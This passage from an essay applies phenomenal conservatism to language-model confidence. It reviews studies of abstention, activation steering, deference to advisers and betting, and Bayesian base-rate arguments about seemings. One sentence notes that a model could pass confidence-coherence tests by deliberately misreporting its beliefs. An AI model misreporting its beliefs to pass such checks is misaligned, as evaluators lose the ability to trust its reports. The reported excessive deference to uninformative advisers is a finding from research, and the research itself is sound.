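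$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C c + \beta_D d)}}$$

Here *c* is the token confidence from Phase 1 and *d* is a score for the question's difficulty. Abstaining and answering are equally likely when the sum in brackets is zero, which gives an implicit threshold:

$$c^* = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D d}{\beta_C}$$

GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%. Abstention falls gradually around this threshold. With the fitted slope of about −4.9, GPT-4o would abstain 62% of the time at a confidence of 67%, and 38% of the time at 87%. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the subject and wording of the question. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 0.37. But confidence alone left most of the variation in GPT-4o's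 decisions unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart to the share of variance explained) of 0.106.

### Steering the decision

In Phase 3, the researchers tested for causal effects in Gemma, whose activations they could change. They built a steering vector by contrasting two sets of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In one set, its best option was much more probable than abstaining (averages of 0.64 and 0.12), and in the other the two were almost equally probable (0.29 and 0.27).

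Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Of the questions it answered, Gemma got 59.2% right with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% right with the strongest high-confidence steering.

This shows that changing Gemma's activations is enough to change whether it answers. It is less clear whether the vector changes Gemma's confidence, because the contrast used to derive it included the probability of abstaining. The vector may partly steer Gemma away from the abstention option, regardless of how confident Gemma is in its answer.

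The researchers attribute 67% of the steering's effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how much confidence Gemma required. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was most probable. The shift in probability is therefore hardly a separate step leading to the decision, and the 67% adds little to the finding that steering has an effect.

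### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told the models how much confidence to require. Each model had to estimate silently the chance that its answer was right, answer if this was above *T*%, and otherwise ask for help. *T* ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely was roughly

$$T^* = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

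with *c* now in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a well-calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious, but it was also very sensitive to its own confidence, since 10 extra points of confidence made up for 18 points of threshold. The corresponding slope was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma had mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

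This phase helps to separate confidence from caution. A witness told to answer only if she is certain may say less, but what she saw doesn't seem any less true to her. Token confidence from Phase 1 is similarly unaffected by the instruction, and it predicted abstention at every threshold. Token confidence measured during Phase 4 is affected, because the real options share their probability with the abstention option, so anything that makes abstaining more likely makes them less likely. A researcher who wants to use token probability to measure how strongly something seems true would have to measure it before giving the model a reason to abstain.

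### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token confidence did. But it predicted abstention in all four models, with and without instructed thresholds, even when the researchers controlled for token confidence. Token confidence also helped predict abstention beyond what stated confidence predicted, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A researcher studying assent who used only token confidence, the more accurate measure, would therefore miss part of what inclines the model to answer.

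Kumaran, Daw and colleagues call token confidence and stated confidence lossy readouts of a richer internal state, meaning that each preserves only some of the information in that state. As evidence, they report that Gemma's activations just before its answer explained a further 27 percentage points of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token confidence explained, and a further 45 points of the variance in token confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. Two separate internal states could also produce this result. Any information the activations held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict when Gemma would abstain (AUROC 0.51), so such information did not seem to guide abstention.

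Kumaran compared stated confidence with token confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He tested four models without reasoning and four with it, counting Qwen 3 235B in both groups. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For token confidence, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

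The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects anything other than how likely the model thinks an answer is to be correct. Suppose a model's stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, and the model committed to every answer it rated above 60%. Its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even if its estimates were inaccurate and predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token confidence that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

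A measure of how strongly something seems true is no worse for following commitment more closely than truth. But an inclination to assent can also come from something other than a claim seeming true. Bengson's scientist, for example, is still drawn to his pet theory although it no longer seems true to him. The extra part of stated confidence could be a learned habit of caution about certain kinds of questions. Kumaran himself suggests that training may reward signals that regulate caution and style without tying them closely to correctness.

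One could test whether stated confidence reflects caution by telling a model that a mistake would do serious harm and then asking how confident it is. Higher stakes should make the model less willing to commit to an answer, but they shouldn't change how strongly the answer seems true. If stated confidence fell along with the willingness to commit, it would be measuring caution.

A different problem is that the activations in Gemma 4 31B look more like a decision already made than a seeming. Just after the answer, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether Gemma would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. Seemings come in degrees, but the probe's scores formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. The clusters may be partly an artifact, though, because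 Kumaran trained the probe to separate the answers on which Gemma abstained from the rest.

Kumaran's steering experiment avoids one weakness of the earlier one. He built a vector from answers with high and low stated confidence, collected before the model had the option to abstain, and removed the component it shared with a similar vector for token confidence. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence with the resulting vector made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. Steering with the corresponding vector for token confidence also changed how often it abstained.

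This is better evidence that something connected with stated confidence can cause a model to hold back. It doesn't show that the state just after the answer normally has this effect, because Kumaran added the vector later, when the model makes its choice. General caution could have the same effect.

### Giving up an answer and finding a better one

If an answer seems only weakly true to a person, they should be more willing to give it up. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own trivia answers and then to answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted.

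The log-probability of an answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.668, whether Gemma would accept it, and adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832. But neither stated confidence (0.524) nor the strength of Gemma's "yes" or "no" (0.531) predicted much better than chance whether a changed answer would be right. About a third of the changed answers were right, whether Gemma had accepted or rejected the original.

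This is roughly what we would expect if stated confidence measured how strongly the first answer seemed true. Someone can start to doubt that Sydney is the capital of Australia without thinking of Canberra. A probe on Gemma's activations just after the answer was slightly better at predicting successful corrections (0.614), and much better when the wrong answer came from another source (0.813 to 0.858). The activations therefore seem to carry some information about whether Gemma can find the right answer, which is different from how strongly the existing answer seems true.

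### Holding on to an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied how models respond to disagreement. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.) They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from the token probabilities. They then gave it advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy and asked for a final answer. Some versions of the second prompt showed Gemma its first answer, while others replaced that answer with "xx".

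Gemma changed its answer less often when it had been confident. Part of this is due to sampling. The researchers drew answers at random according to their probabilities, so a low-probability answer is likely to change on a second draw even if nothing else happens. Gemma's response to advice is more informative about whether confidence guides what it does.

If Gemma has confidence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other one, Bayes' theorem gives these odds that Gemma was right:

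$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

The odds are above 1 when Gemma's confidence, *c*, is greater than the adviser's accuracy, *a*, so Gemma should switch only if *c* is less than *a*. It switched far too easily when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
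| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, but Gemma usually deferred to such an adviser unless its own confidence was at least about 77%. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify, and supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much.

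Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (13.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden), and its confidence in that answer was about 0.21 higher. When the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another model, seeing it no longer reduced switching (33.2% when visible, 31.3% when hidden). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar bias of up to 26% in confidence ratings.

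People also become more confident in an option once they have chosen it, so this bias doesn't rule out token confidence as a measure of strength. But it makes persistence a poor test of strength, since Gemma may keep an answer either because it seemed strongly true or because its earlier answer is visible. Likewise, Gemma could give way to a useless adviser out of deference, with no change in what seems true. Hiding the first answer removes the bias toward it, but not the deference.

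### Bets and diagnoses

Economists often test people's beliefs by having them bet. In 2025, Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether language models' bets go in the same direction as their beliefs, and concluded that models' confidence doesn't align with their actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for confidence and actions to align, without assuming that a model wants to win its bets.

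One study tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical tasks. Each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, so that the stated probability couldn't influence the decision, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

One requirement is that the stated probability should reflect all of the model's information relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% probability of being ill, then diagnoses some and clears the rest. If half of those it diagnosed are ill but only a fifth of those it cleared are, its decisions contain information that is missing from the 30%. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this requirement, though often by little. Using the decision along with the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of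 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models.

The other requirement is that decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Decisions clearly met this requirement in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed it in one, Llama on children with fever. The other six were compatible with it but did not clearly meet it. Stated confidence was usually consistent with the decision but did not fully account for it, much as with abstention. The models that did well on these tests did not always have the most coherent probabilities.

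Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models act on their confidence, using a game in which they could delegate questions. Most models tended to delegate questions on which their earlier token probabilities had been more uncertain, or which they had earlier answered incorrectly, even after Ackerman controlled for superficial features of the questions. He describes this ability as limited and dependent on context.

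Asking a model to bet on its answers can also change those answers, so a bet doesn't simply measure confidence the model already had. *MIRROR* (2026) compared ordinary answers, answers with a neutral confidence rating, and answers on which the model staked points. It attributes about 4 percentage points of the difference in accuracy between ordinary and staked answers to the format, and about 10 to the stakes.

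### Control without anything seeming true

One can accept every result about abstention and still deny that anything seems true to the model, because a signal and a rule for using it are enough to explain what the model does. A thermostat turns on the heating by comparing a signal with a threshold, but the room doesn't seem cold to it. The equation for GPT-4o's abstention has a similar structure.

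Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in causing behavior and other states. They can reply that how strongly something seems true is just how strongly the state inclines someone to assent. On this view, playing that role is enough for the state's strength to be real, unless one thinks that strength must be felt. The thermostat doesn't play the role, because its signal isn't about a claim that it could accept or reject. The models' signals are about particular answers and are related to several kinds of decision, including whether to abstain, reject an answer or revise it.

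The reply makes the thermostat comparison less persuasive, but it is incomplete because credence also guides whether people answer, bet and change their minds. The experiments could therefore have found something that plays the role of credence. Passing the tests that Yamin and colleagues propose wouldn't settle even that because, as they point out, a model could pass by deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

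A functionalist who wants to identify the strength of a seeming by its role needs an effect that credence doesn't have. The best candidate is a push toward assent that persists after the person has rejected the claim, as with the Müller-Lyer lines. None of these experiments tested for such a push. When a model abstained, it may have found the answer tempting and held back, or the answer may not have seemed true to it. Steering doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a vector that makes the model answer might do so by strengthening a seeming, raising a credence or lowering the model's caution.

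## Whether strength settles how much a seeming justifies

Suppose researchers found a number in a language model that measured how strongly a claim seems true, rather than how much the model believes it or how cautious the model is. That number would also measure how much justification the model has only if a seeming's strength determines how much it justifies. Many phenomenal conservatives think it does, at least when there are no defeaters. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio object that justification also depends on what the seeming is about. Their argument uses simple probability, so it applies to a model's numbers as well as to people's seemings.

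### Equal strength and equal justification

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Peter Markie in which someone looks at a walnut tree and it seems to them, out of the blue, that it was planted on April 24, 1914. Suppose it seems to them just as strongly that the thing in front of them is a tree. If strength alone determines initial justification, both beliefs start out equally justified.

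Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call the general claim Content Irrelevance. It holds that if two seemings have the same force and vividness, a person with no other evidence should be equally confident in the two claims. Content can still matter when the person has a defeater, which is further evidence that undermines a seeming. For example, someone who knows they are red-green color-blind has less reason to trust an object's looking red than its looking blue.

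To test it, they translate phenomenal conservatism into probabilities. Let P(*p*) be the prior, the probability that *p* deserves before any evidence. A weak version of the view requires only that a seeming raise this probability:

$$P(p \mid \text{it seems that } p) > P(p)$$

A stronger version requires the result to be above 0.5, because a seeming that left a claim more likely false than true would hardly justify believing it. Huemer's principle is closer to the weak version, since its wording is "at least some degree of justification". Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio mainly attack the strong version and Content Irrelevance.

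### Illness, paintings and sticks

Their simplest case is about judging by eye whether people are ill. Suppose 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people seem ill to an observer. If 1 person in 10 is ill, then out of 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 ill ones will seem ill, and so will 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Someone who seems ill therefore has a 50% chance of being ill. An observer who ignored the base rate and was 90% confident would commit the base-rate fallacy.

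A rarer property makes the effect much larger. Imagine that a painting seems to someone to be the most beautiful in the world. They have an excellent eye: the best painting would seem the best to them with probability 0.999, and any other painting would do so with probability only 0.001. But there are 100,000 paintings, and they had no special reason to expect the best one. The probability that this is the best painting is

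$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.999}{0.00001 \times 0.999 + 0.99999 \times 0.001}$$

which is just below 0.01. About 100 of the other paintings would also have seemed the best.

In the last case, two sticks seem to be exactly the same length. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio suppose that the sticks match exactly with probability 1 in 100,000 and are close but different with probability 1 in 100. They also suppose an even chance that the viewer can detect any difference in length, however small. If not, matching sticks seem to match 90% of the time and close ones 10% of the time. Sticks that aren't even close never seem to match. The probability that the sticks are close but different and seem to match is 0.0005, while the probability that they match and seem to match is 0.0000095. Given that they seem to match, the chance that they do is about 0.02.

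The three seemings could be equally strong, yet they support probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02. If these numbers are reasonable, Content Irrelevance is false, and so is the strong version of phenomenal conservatism. The weak version could still be true, because each seeming made its claim more probable. The painting seeming, for example, raised the probability of its claim by a factor of about 1,000.

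Detailed seemings also cause trouble for a rule that requires a seeming to make its content more likely than not. Suppose an object seems red and round, and that this makes it 60% likely to be red and, independently, 60% likely to be round. The probability that it is both is 36%. If a seeming has ten independent and equally likely details, each needs a probability above 93% for the whole to be more likely than not, so the rule requires near certainty about each detail.

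### Calling the base rate a defeater

A phenomenal conservative can answer that the rarity of illness is a defeater. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio reject this because the priors they use come before all evidence. If a low prior counts as a defeater whenever it keeps the final probability down, then the strong principle is trivial, because any seeming that fails to make its content probable is counted as defeated.

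Their reply works better for the illness case than for the sticks and the painting. People learn how common illness is from sources such as meeting people and reading statistics, so for any actual person the base rate is evidence. A phenomenal conservative can treat it as a defeater without making the principle empty, and can add that the seeming gave the same initial justification as any other of its strength. In the other two cases, people don't need to collect data to see that two lengths can differ in many more ways than they can match, or that at most one of many paintings can be the most beautiful.

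*On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* raises a related problem about defeaters. Smithies argues that one fact defeats the support another gives a claim only if the claim is less probable given both facts than given the supporting fact alone. Explaining defeat therefore seems to require facts about probability that don't come from how things seem. Once a phenomenal conservative accepts such facts, it is hard to see why they should matter only when there is a defeater.

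Smithies also gives cases that don't involve base rates. Suppose the argument "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" clearly seems valid to someone, and they have no conflicting seeming. The argument is invalid, because a burst pipe could also have wet the street. If strength settles justification, this person has good justification for a basic error in logic. Likewise, someone to whom every valid argument seemed invalid would have good justification for believing that those arguments are invalid. Smithies finds this implausible. He accepts that a seeming always gives some justification, but thinks that how much evidence supports a claim also depends on logic and probability. This example is less decisive than the painting, because a phenomenal conservative might accept that a sufficiently confused person has misleading evidence even about logic.

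### The oomph view

The calculations so far treat a seeming as a fact that someone learns about themselves. They find out that the sticks seem to match, then ask how likely a match is given that fact. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think phenomenal conservatives should reject this picture. On what they call the oomph view, having a seeming raises the probability of its content more than learning about the seeming would:

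$$P_{\text{having the seeming}}(p) > P(p \mid \text{it seems that } p)$$

For example, the probability that an object is red, given that it will look red, might be 90%. When someone actually sees it and it looks red, the probability might rise to 95%. This is mathematically consistent if the experience directly sets new probabilities for "red" and "not red" and the person's other probabilities adjust to fit, a method known as Jeffrey conditionalization. A phenomenal conservative could then say that when the sticks seem to match, the probability of a match jumps above 0.5.

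One attraction of the view is that it answers an argument by Roger White. Suppose someone is about to look at an object with a 20% chance of being a hand and a 1% chance of being a perfect fake, and that nothing else would look like a hand. If they learn only that it looks like a hand, the probability of a fake rises from 1% to about 5% (0.01 out of 0.21). It is odd for the appearance of a hand to be evidence for a fake one. Moretti replies in *The Bayesian Objection* that White has confused the appearance of a hand with the belief that one is having that appearance. The belief is about the person's mind and would be true even if the hand were fake, whereas the appearance is about the object and its content rules out a fake. The belief and the appearance can therefore justify different things, which is close to the oomph view.

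The view could also explain why someone may trust their own impression over an equally reliable friend's. If horse B seems to them to have won a race, and horse A seems to the friend to have won, they have the first seeming but only know about the second.

But the oomph view gets these results by loosening the connection to base rates, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think this makes it implausible. Suppose someone with their eyes closed learns for certain that the painting in front of them will seem the most beautiful in the world. They should think there is only about a 1% chance that it is. On the oomph view, they can then open their eyes, have exactly the experience they expected, and rationally become more than 50% confident.

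A second example shows that they could even predict the increase. Someone is about to open their eyes and has an 80% chance of having some color seeming, which would be correct with probability 0.9, and a 20% chance of having none. The probability that no seeming will deceive them is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92$$

On the oomph view, any color seeming they have will raise the probability that its content is true to 95%. If they have none, they will be certain that none has deceived them. So they know in advance that either way they will soon be at least 95% confident of not being deceived, but for now they should be only 92% confident.

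Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio admit that something like this can be rational in other cases. Suppose an object is equally likely to be yellow, orange or red, and the viewer can recognize orange but can't tell yellow or red from orange. The probability of orange starts at one third. It rises to 1 if the object is orange and to one half if it is yellow or red, so the viewer can know beforehand that it will rise. But this happens because the viewer may be unsure what their evidence is. In the color-seeming example, the viewer knows exactly what seeming they have, so that defense doesn't apply.

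Even if the oomph view is right, it doesn't give users a special reason to trust a language model's numbers. A user who reads "95%" learns at most that something seems true to the model. The user doesn't have the seeming, so they don't get the extra justification, and the number is ordinary evidence that they should weigh along with base rates.

### Huemer's replies

In *Evidence Is Seemings*, which draws on his side of a 2024 debate with Lasonen-Aarnio, Huemer responds to an argument about prior probabilities that is more extreme than the ones above. In a continuous space, the prior probability that two lines have exactly the same length is 0. By Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of 0, so the fact that two lines seem equal could never be evidence that they are.

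He argues that space might not be continuous, in which case an exact match would have some positive probability, and that human eyesight is limited, so two lines only ever appear approximately equal. He adds that if some being could see exact lengths, the probability of its having any one exact appearance would also be zero, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

Only the second point has much force against the case of the sticks, where an exact match already has a positive prior. If the sticks seem only approximately equal, the probability that they are is 1, because the example assumes that sticks that aren't at least close never seem to match. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio answer that exact seemings are at least possible, and that a principle meant to hold necessarily should cover them. They add that restricting what can seem true fixes only one example.

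One could extend Huemer's reply to cover the painting case by denying that anything can look like the most beautiful painting in the world, as opposed to an extraordinarily beautiful one. This doesn't work for the illness case, since people do look ill. There a phenomenal conservative needs the other reply, that people have learned the base rate.

Huemer also says in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* that a phenomenal conservative might reasonably add the axioms of probability as constraints on rational belief. But this wouldn't deal with the base-rate cases, because the axioms only constrain how a person's probabilities fit together at one time. Someone who becomes 90% confident that the painting is the best and 10% confident that it isn't satisfies them.

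Huemer's replies are enough to defend his own principle, since it requires only that a seeming give some justification. They give less support to the idea that equally strong seemings give equal justification. That idea is easiest to defend as a claim about initial justification, with learned base rates counted among the defeaters. Even then, it is hard to defend for claims that are improbable before anyone learns anything.

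### Verdicts and inputs

If a well-calibrated model read descriptions of the 1,000 patients in the illness case and couldn't distinguish among those who seem ill, it would give each of them a 50% probability of being ill. That figure already reflects how rare the illness is. It is a conclusion about what to believe after weighing the evidence, whereas under phenomenal conservatism the strength of a seeming must help justify that conclusion.

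Treating the verdict as an input would count the base rate twice. Someone might take the 50% as a measure of how strongly a patient seems ill, then adjust for the base rate of one in ten. Combining even odds with that base rate gives 10%, the same answer they would have reached without reading the description.

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability of illness to everyone who seems ill. This figure looks more like an input, since it ignores how common illness is. But if strength settles how much a seeming justifies, the model is justified in being 90% confident about claims that are true only half the time. This is the error that Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe.

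A base model's probabilities are probably closer to verdicts than to inputs, because training pushes them to match how often each continuation occurs. Good calibration would suggest that stated confidence is a verdict too. If a model writes "95%" after almost everything, its stated confidence doesn't reflect base rates, but it doesn't reflect most other things either, so it would be a poor input.

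A defender of the view that strength settles justification could say that verdicts can be seemings. An experienced doctor may look at a patient and find a rare disease only faintly plausible, because years of practice have made its rarity part of how things look. Strength and justification would then agree without any calculation. But that is because the doctor's experience has already adjusted the strength to suit the content, and a less experienced person's equally strong impression might deserve much less confidence.

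Researchers could help to distinguish the two in a model by giving it the same patient descriptions while changing the stated base rate. If only 1 person in 100 is ill, the correct probability for someone who seems ill falls from 50% to about 8%. A verdict should fall with it, but a measure of how ill the patient seems should stay roughly the same, since a pale, feverish person looks no healthier in a town where illness is rare.

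### Strength as a change in odds

Perhaps strength corresponds to how far a seeming should move someone's confidence. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(p \mid \text{seems})}{P(\text{not } p \mid \text{seems})} = \frac{P(p)}{P(\text{not } p)} \times \frac{P(\text{seems} \mid p)}{P(\text{seems} \mid \text{not } p)}$$

The last fraction multiplies the odds. In the illness case it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

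| Case | Probability before | Odds multiplied by | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Most beautiful painting | 0.00001 | 999 | 0.0099 |
| Matching sticks | 0.00001 | about 1,900 | 0.019 |

On this proposal, equally strong seemings multiply the odds of a claim by the same factor, and the resulting probability also depends on the base rate. This explains how a seeming can strongly support a claim that remains improbable. The proposal also lets several seemings combine in any order. Independent factors of 9 and 3 multiply the odds by 27 whichever comes first. If each seeming instead reset the claim's probability, the order would matter. A seeming that set it to 0.9 followed by one that set it to 0.6 would leave it at 0.6, and the reverse order would leave it at 0.9.

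But the factor depends on how well a person can detect the thing in question, which may have little to do with how strong the seeming feels. Two people might have equally strong impressions that someone is ill. If each has this impression of 90% of ill people, but one also has it of 10% of healthy people and the other of 40%, their factors are 9 and 2.25. A defender could define strength as the factor itself, but then a person wouldn't necessarily feel how strong a seeming is.

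Using the same factor for every content also gives strange results. Suppose an object seems red, seems round and seems red-and-round, all equally strongly. Redness and roundness are independent, with priors of 0.1 each, so the prior for both together is 0.01. If each seeming multiplies the odds of its own content by 9, the probabilities of red and round each rise to 0.5, but the probability of red-and-round rises to only about 0.083. The object would then be 83% likely to have exactly one of the two properties, although it seems to have both. If the evidence for the two properties is independent, the odds of red-and-round should rise by a factor of 33. So even in this version of the proposal, the factor has to depend on the content of the seeming.

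Language models offer something that looks similar. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, divided an answer's token probability after a question by its probability without the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{short generic prompt})}$$

One way to choose between multiple-choice options without penalizing unusual wordings is to compare how much the question raises each option's probability. One question asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the best option is "Whirlpool bath". A model might give "Bathtub" a much higher probability, but that isn't one of the options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and "Whirlpool bath" has 0.001. After a generic prompt such as "the answer is:", their probabilities are 0.002 and 0.00001.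 The question has doubled the probability of "Puddle" but multiplied that of "Whirlpool bath" by 100, so the method chooses "Whirlpool bath".

With the largest version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of commonsense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. On a separate set of easy science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The generic prompt matters because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, a model's estimates of an answer's probability vary wildly without any context.

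Dividing by the second probability corrects for how common the answer's wording is, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, but its rarity has no bearing on whether whirlpool baths are good for submerging oneself. The question also isn't evidence for the answer. Asking for the capital of Australia makes "Canberra" much more probable as text but gives no reason to think that Canberra is the capital.

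The ratio is also a doubtful measure of strength because a false answer on the right topic can score highly. By Bayes' theorem, if both probabilities come from one consistent distribution, the ratio equals the factor by which the answer raises the probability of the question, and "Sydney" makes a question about Australia much more likely. The evaluation in Gemma raises the same difficulty, since it might measure whether an answer fits the question. Holtzman and colleagues' method corrects well for wording, but it isn't the model's counterpart to the factor of 9.

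### What calibration can show

If strength doesn't settle how much a seeming justifies, perhaps accuracy does. Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified when it is formed in a way that usually produces true beliefs. If language models have beliefs, then for a reliabilist, tests of their accuracy bear directly on whether those beliefs are justified. For example, if 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right, the process that produces those answers is right 90% of the time.

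For a reliabilist, the accuracy of the answers still justifies them. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in a group of answers and 90% of them are right. Its confidence is badly calibrated, but the answers still come from a reliable process. A reliabilist can use calibration to judge whether stated confidence is a good guide to how reliable the process is. That reliability also depends on how broadly one defines the process. A model might be right about 90% of capital cities but only half of those that have moved in the last century, and a question about Brazil's capital belongs to both groups.

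Phenomenal conservatives deny that justification depends on reliability. Huemer holds that a brain in a vat has justified beliefs even though almost all of them are false. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, he also considers someone who uses a reliable method that doesn't seem reliable to them, and he thinks they wouldn't be justified in trusting it. The reliabilist Goldman allows a weaker sense of "justified" in which a deceived person's beliefs can be justified, so part of the disagreement may be about which sense matters.

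For a phenomenal conservative, a strong but unreliable seeming justifies a belief until something defeats it. Poor calibration could be an undercutting defeater, but only for someone who has evidence of it. Huemer treats careless thinking the same way. He imagines people discovering that they make more mistakes when they think too long before judging. They would then have reason to distrust their careful judgments instead of their hasty ones, even though the careful ones might still seem true to them.

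Similarly, if a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, this doesn't show that those answers seem only weakly true to it. Researchers who read the test results have a reason to discount the model's confidence, but the model has that reason only if the results are available to it, for example in its prompt. Researchers could therefore tell a model about its record and see which numbers change. A number that measures belief should fall, while one that measures how strongly answers seem true might not, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

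Laurence BonJour and others take a middle position, on which a seeming justifies a belief only if the person has some reason to think their seemings are reliable. Calibration results could supply such a reason. Huemer objects that this requirement leads to a regress, because any evidence of reliability would need further evidence that it was reliable.

The same disagreement affects how much the source of a model's confidence matters. Suppose training rewarded a model for sounding sure, so it now finds its answers compelling. Huemer discusses a comparable case. Because of an irrational belief, someone writes in their diary that they petted a black cat, then reads the entry ten years later with no memory of the mistake. He thinks they are then perfectly justified in believing the diary. By this reasoning, a seeming that came from bad training could still justify a belief, as long as whoever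 has it knows nothing about the training. Reliabilists would disagree, because the process produces too many false beliefs.

Relying on defeaters creates a problem if all justification comes from seemings, as Huemer's stronger claims hold. The evidence that a seeming is unreliable must then rest on other seemings, and the two could defeat each other. *The Problem of Mutual Defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues that the only solution is to rely on justified beliefs that don't ultimately rest on appearances, so phenomenal conservatives should adopt a weaker version of their view. In practice, test results avoid this problem when researchers can compare a model's answers with a list of correct ones.

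### Moral claims without an answer key

Measuring calibration requires a list of correct answers, and no such list exists for many moral questions. This matters because phenomenal conservatism is especially attractive in ethics. Pushing a man in front of a moving train seems wrong to people when they think about it, and Huemer holds that this is good enough reason to think it is wrong unless a defeater appears. If something like this were true of language models, the strength of their moral seemings would matter a great deal, but nobody could check it by measuring calibration.

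The base-rate approach has the same problem. Doctors can find out how common an illness is by testing people. But to find out what share of a certain kind of moral claim is true, someone would first have to judge those claims, presumably by how they seem, so there is no independent prior from which to calculate a change in odds.

Researchers can still measure how consistently a model makes moral choices. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the other 680, neither action was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die.

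They put each scenario to the models in six forms, using three ways of asking and both orders of the two actions. They sampled several answers to each form, used rules to match each answer to an action, and took the share of answers that chose it as the action's probability. This is semantic confidence applied to choices. They then averaged over the six forms and measured uncertainty by the entropy:

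$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With two actions, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of 0.5. It is about 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when the model always makes the same choice.

An average of 0.5 can arise in different ways. One model might choose each action half the time however the question is worded. Another might always choose whichever action comes first, which also averages to 0.5 across the two orders. The second model's choices reflect the order of the options and may not reflect any view on the moral question. To separate these cases, Scherrer and colleagues also calculated the average entropy within each question form, which is 0.69 for the first model and 0 for the second, and measured how much the choices differed between forms.

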